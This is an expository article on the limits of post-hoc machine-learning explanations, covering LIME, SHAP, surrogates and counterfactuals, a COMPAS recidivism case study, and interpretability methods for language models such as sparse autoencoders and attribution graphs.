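# Limitations of post-hoc explanations of complex models: partial views, sensitivity to small changes, and false assurance of robustness or fairness

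## What post-hoc explanations are and how they are produced

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour, produced after training without changing the model. For example, a lender may train a model on the records of past borrowers and use it to score new applicants. The model converts an applicant's input features, such as income and existing debt, into a score, and the calculation may involve millions of numbers set during training. A separate method then produces a short statement about the result, for instance that low income counted against the applicant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) mentions dozens of such methods within a single family, feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its contribution to a prediction.

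Most of these methods exist because the model is a black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) points out that the term covers both models whose workings nobody can follow, such as deep neural networks, and models that a company keeps secret, such as a scoring formula that may be quite simple.

The alternative is to build a model that a person can read from the start, such as a list of three or four if-then rules or a points system with a handful of entries. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on such models, which are their own explanations, instead of on explained black boxes. She calls the widely assumed trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features. In her own work on power-grid failures in New York City, competing algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a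 fixed data set, and the team gained more by reading the models and correcting the data. For images, she claims only that some forms of readability come without a loss of accuracy. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start instead from the premise that the best accuracy on large data sets often comes from models that even experts struggle to interpret. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing. Their example is attention, the weighting that a language model gives to the words of its input, which researchers first took for a readable account of the model and later came to doubt.

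### Gradients and heat maps

In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the features, the weights already show how much each feature counts. A neural network has no such single set of weights, but close to any one input a linear approximation usually exists, and calculus supplies it. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to image recognition. Let $S_c(I)$ be the network's score for class $c$ (say, "dog") on image $I$. Near a particular image $I_0$,

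$$S_c(I)\approx w^{T}I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The vector $w$ is the input gradient. For each pixel and colour channel, it holds the rate at which the class score would change if that value changed slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes all these rates. To draw the heat map (or saliency map), Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values and kept the largest among each pixel's colour channels. A bright spot marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. In a loan model, the gradient for income is the change in score per extra pound at the applicant's current income.

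Later methods build on this one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which accumulates the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the input $x$, so that the attributions add up to the difference between the two outputs $F(x)-F(x')$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

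Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses averaged gradients to weight the feature maps in a network's last convolutional layer, which still retain rough positions in the image. It then sums the weighted maps into a coarse heat map, which was 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks they used.

### LIME

Gradients require access to the inside of the model. LIME requires only the ability to send it inputs and read the outputs. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) set it out in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the method first rewrites the input as a list of parts that a person can recognise and that are either present or absent: the words of a text, or patches of similar pixels in a picture. It then removes parts at random, many times over, and records the model's output for each altered version. Versions close to the original receive a high weight and distant ones a low weight. Finally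 it fits a simple linear model to these weighted records, and the coefficients are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $f$ is the black box, $z$ is an altered input, and $z'$ lists which of its parts are present or absent. $D$ is a distance, and the width $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight $\pi_x$ falls as the distance grows. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it a hard limit by setting the penalty to infinity for any linear model with more than $K$ non-zero coefficients.

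Suppose a bank scores applicants on two features, income and debts, and approves those who score at least 0.5. In this invented example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £20,000 scores 0.10, while a typical applicant has an income of £45,000 and debts of £5,000. "Removing" a feature here means replacing its value with the typical one, which gives four versions of the application, including the original. Each version's weight halves with every feature replaced.

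| Income | Debt | Model's score | LIME weight | LIME's linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 (own) | £20,000 (own) | 0.10 | 1 | 0.12 |
| £30,000 (own) | £5,000 (typical) | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| £45,000 (typical) | £20,000 (own) | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| £45,000 (typical) | £5,000 (typical) | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

With $K=2$ the penalty is zero, and weighted least squares gives $g=0.78-0.42\,z'_{\text{income}}-0.24\,z'_{\text{debt}}$, where each $z'$ is 1 if the applicant's own value is kept and 0 otherwise. The explanation would therefore list low income (−0.42) ahead of high debt (−0.24). The fit is not exact in any row, because low income lowers this model's output more when debt is also high, and a sum of separate terms cannot represent that interaction.

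### SHAP

SHAP starts from a question in game theory: when several players earn a sum together, how much of it is due to each? Shapley's rule is to let the players join one at a time, note how much each adds on joining, and average over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee treat the features as players and the prediction as the sum to divide. If $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, feature $i$ receives

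$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With two features there are two orders, each with weight one half. If unknown features are set to the typical applicant's values, the table supplies all four values of $v$. Adding income first moves the score from 0.70 to 0.40, a change of −0.30. Adding it after debt moves the score from 0.58 to 0.10, a change of −0.48. Income's Shapley value is the average of these changes, −0.39. For debt the two changes are −0.12 and −0.30, which average to −0.21. Adding both Shapley values to the base score gives 0.70 − 0.39 − 0.21 = 0.10, which is the applicant's score.

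Lundberg and Lee require that exact sum, which they call local accuracy, along with two other properties. One is that an absent feature receives zero. The other, consistency, is that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same regardless of the other features, its attribution must not fall. They show that, once "absent" is defined, the Shapley values are the only additive attribution with all three properties. They also show that a LIME-style regression yields the Shapley values if given the right weights. In the loan example, those weights force the regression to fit the first and last rows exactly and count the two middle rows equally, which accounts for the entire gap between −0.42 and −0.39.

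This kind of uniqueness depends on which properties one starts from. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole change in output to the first input, which is the smaller one, while Shapley's rule assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

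Cost is a practical matter. Twenty features already have more than a million subsets, so software estimates the Shapley values from a sample.

### Surrogate models and counterfactual explanations

A surrogate model is a readable model trained to imitate the black box, rather than a method for dividing a single score among features. One collects a set of inputs, records the black box's decision on each, and trains a rule list, a small decision tree or a linear formula to reproduce those decisions, whether or not they were correct. For the bank, the result might be "refuse if income is below £35,000 and debt is above £10,000, otherwise approve". Rudin says that "explanation" in the field most often means a separate model of this kind. She thinks the word is misleading and would prefer "summary of predictions".

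Fidelity measures how good the copy is. *Fairwashing* (2019) gives the usual formula, for a surrogate $c$, a black box $b$ and a set of inputs $X$:

$$\text{fidelity}(c)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbb{1}\big[c(x)=b(x)\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the two decisions agree and 0 when they differ. A surrogate that matches the bank's model on 930 of 1,000 applicants has a fidelity of 93 percent.

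Counterfactual explanations take yet another form. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, offer the pattern of an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have received it on £45,000. The statement gives a change in the facts that would have changed the outcome, and the applicant need not understand the model to use it. To find one, a computer keeps the model fixed and searches for an altered input $x'$ that reaches the desired output $y'$ while staying near the original $x$:

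$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x').$$

In practice, the search runs repeatedly with increasing $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target. For the distance $d$, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes, each divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data (its median absolute deviation). Adding up absolute changes favours answers that alter only a few features, and the division makes changes in features with different units, such as income and age, comparable.

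In the loan example, an income of £45,000 with unchanged debt gives 0.58, so "you would have been approved if your income had been £45,000" is true. Cutting the debt to £5,000 without changing income gives only 0.40, a refusal. Income's Shapley value is lower than its actual effect here, 0.48, because it also averages in the smaller effect that income has when debt is typical. The counterfactual is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to do next, though the nearest one is not always the best. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several, since the smallest change may involve something the applicant cannot change.

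### Fidelity, faithfulness and the range of an explanation

A surrogate can agree with a model's outputs without reflecting how the model produces them. For example, a bank's model might use only income, while a surrogate uses only job title. If job titles track income closely, the surrogate may reach a fidelity of 95 percent even though its rules never mention income. Such a surrogate lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and warn against using human judgement to test for faithfulness. People who need an explanation don't know the model's workings well enough to check whether the explanation matches them.

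Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness. The first is that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way. Fidelity tests rely on this assumption, and the job-title surrogate shows how strong it is. The second is that a model reasons similarly on similar inputs with similar outputs, so its explanations should also be similar. The third, which heat maps rely on, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently. It justifies erasure tests, which delete the highest-scoring parts and check whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not fully endorse these assumptions. They expect any explanation simpler than its model to fail somewhere, so they ask for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes or no. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still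 describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, since the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. A local explanation covers one prediction. The gradient, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual statements are all local. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour across a whole population, as the bank's surrogate rule does. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature may matter greatly for one case and little overall, or the reverse. Local explanations can also be combined into a global summary. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes the common method of adding up each feature's absolute attributions over many inputs.

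Several of the methods above run the model on many off-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those it receives in use. LIME greys out patches of a photograph. SHAP, as most software estimates it, fills in the unknown features with values from other people's records, which can pair one applicant's £12,000 income with another's £900,000 mortgage. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected as early as 2017 that such combinations might distort attributions, because the training data contained nothing like them. Sarpong and Commey describe two ways to fill in the unknown features. A marginal value function ignores the known features, so it allows unrealistic combinations. A conditional value function draws only on cases that fit the known features, which keeps the inputs realistic but requires a good estimate of how all the features vary together. The two agree in general only when the features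 are independent, unlike income and debt.

Counterfactual searches can also produce impossible inputs. When Wachter and colleagues ran a plain search on law-school data in which race was coded as 0 or 1, it returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They then ran the search with race fixed at each permitted value and kept the closer solution. They stress that a useful counterfactual must describe a world that is possible as well as near.

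### What people want to know, and from whom

People use explanations to learn what a model relies on, whether it will still work well when the inputs change, and whether it is fair. An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues touches on the first two questions. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94 percent accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. But "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class. It was a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without any real connection to it. The classifier could therefore be expected to do worse on text from elsewhere, which its accuracy on the held-back posts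 did not show.

Fairness calls for a definition before anyone can measure it. The one that recurs in this literature is demographic parity, which compares how often two groups receive a decision. Groups differ here in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law or an ethical rule forbids discrimination. Suppose that 200 men and 100 women apply to the bank, and that it approves 120 of the men and 40 of the women. The approval rates are 60 and 40 percent, and the demographic parity gap is the difference, 20 percentage points. With $\hat y=1$ for approval and $s$ for the group, the formula is

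$$\big|P(\hat y=1\mid s=1)-P(\hat y=1\mid s=0)\big|.$$

The gap depends only on the decisions and the group labels, so anyone who has both can compute it, for a surrogate as readily as for the black box. It can be large in a model that never receives the applicant's sex, if income differs between the groups, and zero in a model that uses sex directly. Explanations of single decisions provide more limited evidence about fairness. Wachter and colleagues observe that if the nearest counterfactual for a refused applicant changes her race, the decision depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race played no part, because it reveals only some of the facts on which the decision depends. They expect statistics over many decisions to be better for finding systematic bias.

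Explanations also depend on who supplies them. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative from adversarial settings. Engineers debugging their own classifier are in a cooperative setting, as is a company developing a skin-cancer tool with the doctors who will use it. Everyone involved benefits from an accurate explanation, and a misleading one hurts the people who produced it. A bank that has refused a loan is in an adversarial setting. The applicant may want to contest the decision as discriminatory, and the bank benefits from an explanation that gives her little to contest. In some jurisdictions the law may require the bank to explain its decision, but the bank chooses the explanation method and its settings. It can serve its own interest without being dishonest, because several defensible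 explanations of the same refusal may be available and it can pick among them. Explanations can also be manipulated deliberately, and Baniecki and Biecek catalogue methods that alter the data or the model to change what an explanation shows.

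## A linear explanation of the COMPAS recidivism score

Outsiders sometimes have to explain a model from its outputs alone because its owner keeps the rest secret. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is such a model. Northpointe, an American company that now trades as equivant, sells it to courts and jails to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It uses criminal records and part of a 137-item questionnaire to produce risk scores from 1 to 10, but the company does not publish the weights. COMPAS is still in use. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 University of New Mexico report, examines four years of its predictions at one jail.

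### ProPublica's regression

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated whether the scores were biased against Black defendants. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters got the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. They kept the 11,757 people the county had scored before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, with exceptions for minor matters such as traffic tickets.

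The reporters then fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 defendants. This is a linear model of the logarithm of the odds, here the odds that a defendant's score was medium or high (5 to 10) and not low (1 to 4). With $p$ for the probability of a medium or high score, the main terms were

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=-1.526+0.477\,\text{Black}+1.308\,\text{under 25}-1.356\,\text{over 45}+0.269\,\text{priors}+0.686\,\text{reoffended}+\cdots$$

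"Priors" is a count of earlier offences, and the other variables shown are 1 or 0. The omitted terms cover sex, other racial groups and whether the charge was a misdemeanour. The race coefficient, 0.477, multiplies the odds by 1.61. For a man aged 25 to 45 with no priors who faces a felony charge and does not reoffend, the formula gives a 17.9 percent chance of a medium or high score if he is white and 25.9 percent if he is Black. The second figure is 45 percent higher, which is the difference ProPublica published. That difference applies to this reference case, and for a man under 25 who is otherwise the same, the coefficients give 27 percent. For COMPAS's separate score for violent offences, ProPublica reported a difference of 77 percent, based on 4,020 defendants.

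ProPublica also counted errors among 7,214 defendants. Of those who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Of those who did reoffend, 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had received a low score. These counts require no assumption about how COMPAS works, but they do depend on the two-year data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported an important processing error in that data. Northpointe disputed ProPublica's analysis from the start. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by criminologists, called ProPublica's statistics faulty and concluded that ProPublica had not shown COMPAS itself to be racially biased.

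### How the score depends on age

The regression includes whether the defendant later reoffended, which cannot be an input to COMPAS because nobody knows it when the county scores the defendant. The regression therefore makes more sense as a test for disparity among comparable defendants than as a copy of the score. But ProPublica wrote in its news story that the test had isolated the effect of race from those of age, sex, criminal history and reoffending. A reader could easily take this as a claim about what goes into the score, as Rudin does. She calls the regression a linear explanation model and argues that ProPublica had no grounds for concluding that COMPAS relied on the same features.

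Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) set out the objection in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, starting from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which gives the violent-offence score as a weighted sum. The score falls with age and with age at first arrest, and rises with three subscales: history of violence, education and work, and past noncompliance. Under that formula, people of any given age score lowest if they were first arrested at that age and have the minimum on every subscale. On a plot of raw scores against age, these people should form a straight lower edge.

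The COMPAS violent-offence score falls with age along a curve, which Rudin and colleagues approximated with joined straight segments fitted to data from 92 people. The score falls by 0.205 points for each year of age up to about 22, by 0.070 up to about 35, by 0.040 up to about 48 and by 0.026 after that. These are raw scores, before the software converts them to a scale of 1 to 10. The general score also curves with age, but less sharply.

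ProPublica's regression used three age bands rather than a straight line in age. It assigned the same age effect to everyone in a band, which fits the curve badly where it is steepest. The fitted curve drops by 0.92 between the ages of 18 and 24, within the youngest band, and by only 1.12 over the next twenty years. Race and age are correlated in the Broward County data. If the Black defendants under 25 were younger on average than the white defendants under 25, their age alone would give them higher scores, and the regression would attribute the difference to race.

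Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each score and used criminal history, with and without race, to predict the remainder. They tried four methods, from a linear model to boosted decision trees. Adding race reduced the typical error by only 2 to 3 percent (for boosted trees on the general score, from 0.521 to 0.506). They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

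They acknowledge that this conclusion is a hypothesis about a secret model. The improvement from adding race was small, but it appeared in all eight comparisons. Criminal history also explained little of what remained of the score after they subtracted the effect of age, and the team lacked the twelve questionnaire items on education and work and the ten on substance abuse. They suspect that these subscales correlate strongly with race. Their analysis undermines ProPublica's evidence for a race effect but doesn't rule one out.

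### A score that uses age alone

A small invented example shows how a regression can produce a race effect that is absent from the score. Suppose a score depends only on age: it is 8 at age 20 and 2 at ages 30 and 40. Group A has two members, aged 20 and 40. Group B has two members, both aged 30. An analyst who sees only the ages, groups and scores fits a straight line in age plus a term for group, and least squares gives

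$$\text{score}=11-0.3\times\text{age}+3\times A,$$

where $A$ is 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B. The slope comes entirely from group A, whose scores fall by 6 points over 20 years. At age 30 that line would pass through 5, but the members of group B score 2, and the regression accounts for the gap with a 3-point penalty for belonging to group A.

| Group | Age | Actual score | Regression |
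|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| A | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| A (nobody in the data) | 30 | 2 | 5 |

The regression matches all four people exactly, so its fidelity on the data is 100 percent, but the penalty does not exist. A more flexible age curve would not show which rule produced the scores. No age occurs in both groups, so the four scores fit the age-only rule and a rule that penalises group A equally well. Groups overlap more in real data, but Rudin and colleagues found a milder form of the problem with COMPAS. For every model they built that used race, they found another without race that was almost as accurate.

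Someone who could run the score on new inputs would find the answer at once by entering a 30-year-old from group A and getting a 2. A partial dependence curve automates that kind of check. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) describes the method as setting one feature to a chosen value for everyone, leaving the other features alone and averaging the model's outputs. Here the average is 3.5 whether all four people are put in group A or group B, so the group effect is zero. ProPublica could not run this check on COMPAS because it had the scores but not the software.

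Group A still fares worse under the age-only score, with an average of 5 against group B's 2. If a court detained everyone who scored 5 or more, it would detain half of group A and nobody in group B. Evidence that a score uses an attribute does not establish that it produces unequal outcomes, or vice versa. Rudin and colleagues report a real example, in which a simple model based only on a defendant's age was as unfair as COMPAS by the definition ProPublica chose. The objection about the age curve therefore doesn't change the error rates ProPublica reported. It also gives no reason to think unequal error rates are acceptable, which is a question about how courts should treat people.

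### The vendor's reply and what remains secret

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe that the formula in the guide was an informal description for practitioners, and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. This comes close to conceding that age enters the score non-linearly. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote this reply and answer that the guide contains an equation. They had taken it literally themselves, and they say practitioners or reporters could easily do the same.

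Two of the company's technical criticisms are stronger. When Rudin and colleagues tested whether age mattered beyond their fitted curve, they always left in the data age at first arrest, which is correlated with age. They also counted criminal charges, whereas COMPAS counts arrests. When they redid part of the analysis with arrests, they saw a somewhat clearer relation between criminal history and the general score, so COMPAS may depend on criminal history more than their first article suggested.

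equivant's 2018 post *Continuing the Conversation On Bias* states that race is not part of the assessment. Even if that is correct, it does not show how much the score depends on answers that correlate with race. One question on the form, for example, is about how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage.

The company also objects to the frequent claim that COMPAS uses 137 inputs. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* explains that most of these items assess a defendant's needs and are not used to predict risk. This weakens one of Rudin's arguments against complicated scores. She calculates that if 1 percent of entries contain a typing error, more than half of all forms with 130 entries will contain at least one (73 percent, if errors are independent). But the violent-offence score uses at most 26 items, as Rudin and colleagues accept. With 26 items, 23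 percent of forms would contain an error, so many people would still be scored on faulty data.

Jackson and Mendoza say that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and scoring process. Defendants do not have this access. In *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2016), the state's supreme court addressed this by requiring any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score to warn that the company has invoked its proprietary rights to prevent disclosure of how the factors are weighed. In 2020, Rudin and colleagues reported that Northpointe was trying to make the model public under a patent, and welcomed this as a big change.

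Without the formula, outsiders cannot confirm the age curve, measure what the missing subscales contribute, or tell an error from a design choice. Rudin and colleagues found a man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, whose violent-offence score was 1, the lowest possible. The cause could be a typing error, a mistake in the calculation, or a formula that gives his record little weight. ProPublica, by contrast, published its data and code, which let Rudin and colleagues find fault with its regression. Other researchers later used the same records to show that explanations can hide a classifier's reliance on race or make an unfair model look fair.

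### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues more generally from cases like this that an explanation matching a black box on every possible input would be equivalent to it and could replace it. A simple explanation of a model too complex to understand must therefore differ from the model on some inputs. In her example, an explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and someone who cannot tell which cases those are cannot safely rely on it for any prediction.

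The argument works well against surrogate models, which give an output for every input. The regression in the example gives the wrong output for a 30-year-old in group A. Other explanations cover less and can be accurate but incomplete. "You would have been approved with an income of £45,000" can be exactly true of a bank's model while leaving out nearly everything else about it. Rudin addresses incompleteness in a separate objection, that explanations often omit too much to be useful. She illustrates this with two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". They look almost the same, so a viewer can't learn from either how the network uses the highlighted pixels.

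How much an explanation can leave out depends on what someone wants to do with it. An applicant deciding whether to reapply may need only the one fact about income. For an analyst who wants to forecast a model's outputs, Selbæk and Hammer offer a way to measure whether an explanation is good enough. They add up the effects it assigns to each feature, fit only an overall level, and check how well the sum predicts the model's outputs on data not used to produce the explanation. They tested partial dependence, SHAP, LIME and a fourth method on 13 real data sets. No method was best on every data set, and the ranking depended on how strongly the features were related to one another.

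A good result on that test would not answer the question about COMPAS. In the invented example, the regression would also predict new people perfectly, as long as group A still consisted of 20- and 40-year-olds and group B of 30-year-olds, but it would still be wrong about the group penalty. Rudin's warning therefore matters most when the goal is to learn whether a model uses a protected attribute, since an explanation can match the model on every available case and still give the wrong answer. Her preferred term, "summary of predictions", suits ProPublica's regression well. The regression shows that Black defendants received higher scores than white defendants in the same age band with similar records, which is true despite the age curve.

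### What readable models cost

A second reply to Rudin is that a readable model may predict less well, which in criminal justice could mean more people wrongly detained or released. For this task, she has good evidence that the loss of accuracy is small. She reports that a model of three if-then rules, found by the CORELS algorithm, predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. One version predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin and colleagues cite the model because anyone can read it and object, for instance, to the rule about young men, but they do not recommend using it.

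Evidence from other tasks is more mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, cites a comparison on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which readable models were only slightly less accurate than black-box ensembles. It also cites a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, generally beat deep networks on tables of data. Generalised additive models, which add up one readable curve per feature, also remain competitive on such data, particularly when the data sets are small. Deep networks tend to do better when data are plentiful.

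*XNNTab* (2025) reports results on seven data sets in macro F1, an accuracy measure that counts every class equally and has a maximum of 1. The better of the two traditional readable models tested, logistic regression and a decision tree, trailed the best black box by 0.015 on one data set and by 0.19 on another. XNNTab itself, a neural network that its developers class as fully interpretable, reduced the larger gap to 0.004 but still trailed by 0.064 on a third data set. The accuracy lost by using a readable model thus depends heavily on which one is tried, and a comparison that includes only the simplest will overstate the loss. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) also finds marked differences among sixteen readable methods on 216 data sets. The "interpretability tax" it identifies is longer training time for models built to be especially sparse.

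All these comparisons use fixed data sets, so they leave out correcting the data after reading the model, the step that helped Rudin most in her power-grid work. They may therefore understate how well readable models can perform in practice.

For language models, the question has only recently become testable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs that routes its predictions partly through a library of more than 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels. The paper compares models trained with and without this component, across a thousandfold range of computing power, and reports that the component imposed a small penalty that stayed fixed as scale increased. Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to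 16 times as much computing power. These figures come from the developer, and the model is far smaller than the leading systems. Users can trace an output to labelled concepts, but Steerling-8B is still less readable than a three-rule list because part of each prediction passes through a channel that has no labels.

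## Explaining a language model from some of its parts

The analysts who examined COMPAS had its scores but not its formula. Researchers who study a language model often have every number inside it, but there are billions, so they describe a few components at a time. Such a description can be true of those components but misleading about the whole model.

### Reading a neuron from its strongest sentences

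Google released the language model BERT in 2018. For each sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, and each number is the activation of one artificial neuron. To interpret a neuron, researchers often run a large collection of sentences through the model, sort them by that neuron's activation and read the ones at the top. If the top ten all report sports results, the researchers label the neuron "sports results".

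*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes how a neuron can seem to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron shared one pattern in one text collection and a different pattern in another. The same thing happened with weighted sums of several neurons' activations. The paper traces the illusion to the geometry of BERT's internal space and to the narrow slices of possible English that common text collections cover.

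To see how the two causes combine, suppose a model places each sentence at a point with two coordinates and puts sentences of similar meaning close together. Suppose also that one neuron's activation is the sum of the coordinates.

| Collection | Group of sentences | Position | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Football results | (9, 1) | 10 |
| News | Elections | (4, 3) | 7 |
| Recipes | Baking times | (1, 8) | 9 |
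| Recipes | Shopping lists | (3, 3) | 6 |

Someone working with news would call this a football neuron, and someone working with recipes would call it a baking-time neuron. Each label would fit the sentences that person read. The top sentences in any collection tend to be close together in the space, and nearby sentences have similar meanings, so almost any direction will appear to stand for something. A sentence at (7, 7) would activate the neuron more strongly than any in the table, but neither collection contains one. Pooling the collections would show that the two labels conflict, but not what happens in regions that no collection covers.

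### Sparse autoencoders

Neurons are hard to label partly because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, so that each neuron takes part in several. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate the concepts again. It converts a list of activations $x$ into a much longer list $f$ and then tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=W_d f+b_d .$$

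ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In a typical version, training minimises $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of $f$ to zero. Each entry is a candidate feature, which researchers label by reading the texts that activate it, much as they did with BERT's neurons.

A standard measure of an autoencoder's success is explained variance, the share of the variation in $x$ that the reconstruction reproduces. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) used synthetic data with known features to test whether a good score means that the autoencoder has found the right features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, although they explained about 71 percent of the variance.

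An autoencoder can explain 100 percent of the variance in a model's activations without learning any of the true features. Suppose the true features are "French", which adds (1, 0) to the activations, and "legal", which adds (0, 1). An autoencoder could instead learn the directions (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). These reproduce the activations exactly, since (1, 0) is half the first plus half the second, and (0, 1) is half the first plus half the third. A French legal text needs only one of the learned directions but both of the true ones. If most texts with one feature also have the other, the learned set is therefore sparser on average.

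Nobody knows the true features of activations from real models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were fixed at random values. The random versions scored nearly as high as the trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on sparse probing, which tests whether a few features suffice to predict a property of the text (0.69 against 0.72). They scored slightly higher on causal editing, which tests whether changing features changes the model's behaviour as intended (0.73 against 0.72). Trained features may still be meaningful, but these scores cannot establish that. Madsen and colleagues cite this result in their case against explaining models after training, and add that autoencoders trained from different random starting points produce different sets of features.

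### Attribution graphs

A list of active features does not show how they lead to an output. For that, researchers at the AI company Anthropic developed attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out in detail. The language models they study alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each position. Ameisen and colleagues train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what the MLP layers compute. Its features each read the model's activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. For layer $\ell$, the reconstructed output is

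$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the activations of the features at layer $\ell'$.

Replacing the MLP layers with these reconstructions gives a replacement model. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add "error nodes" that supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and they hold the attention patterns at their original values. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes the first feature's activation times a fixed weight. A graph of these effects can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so software removes those with little influence on the output.

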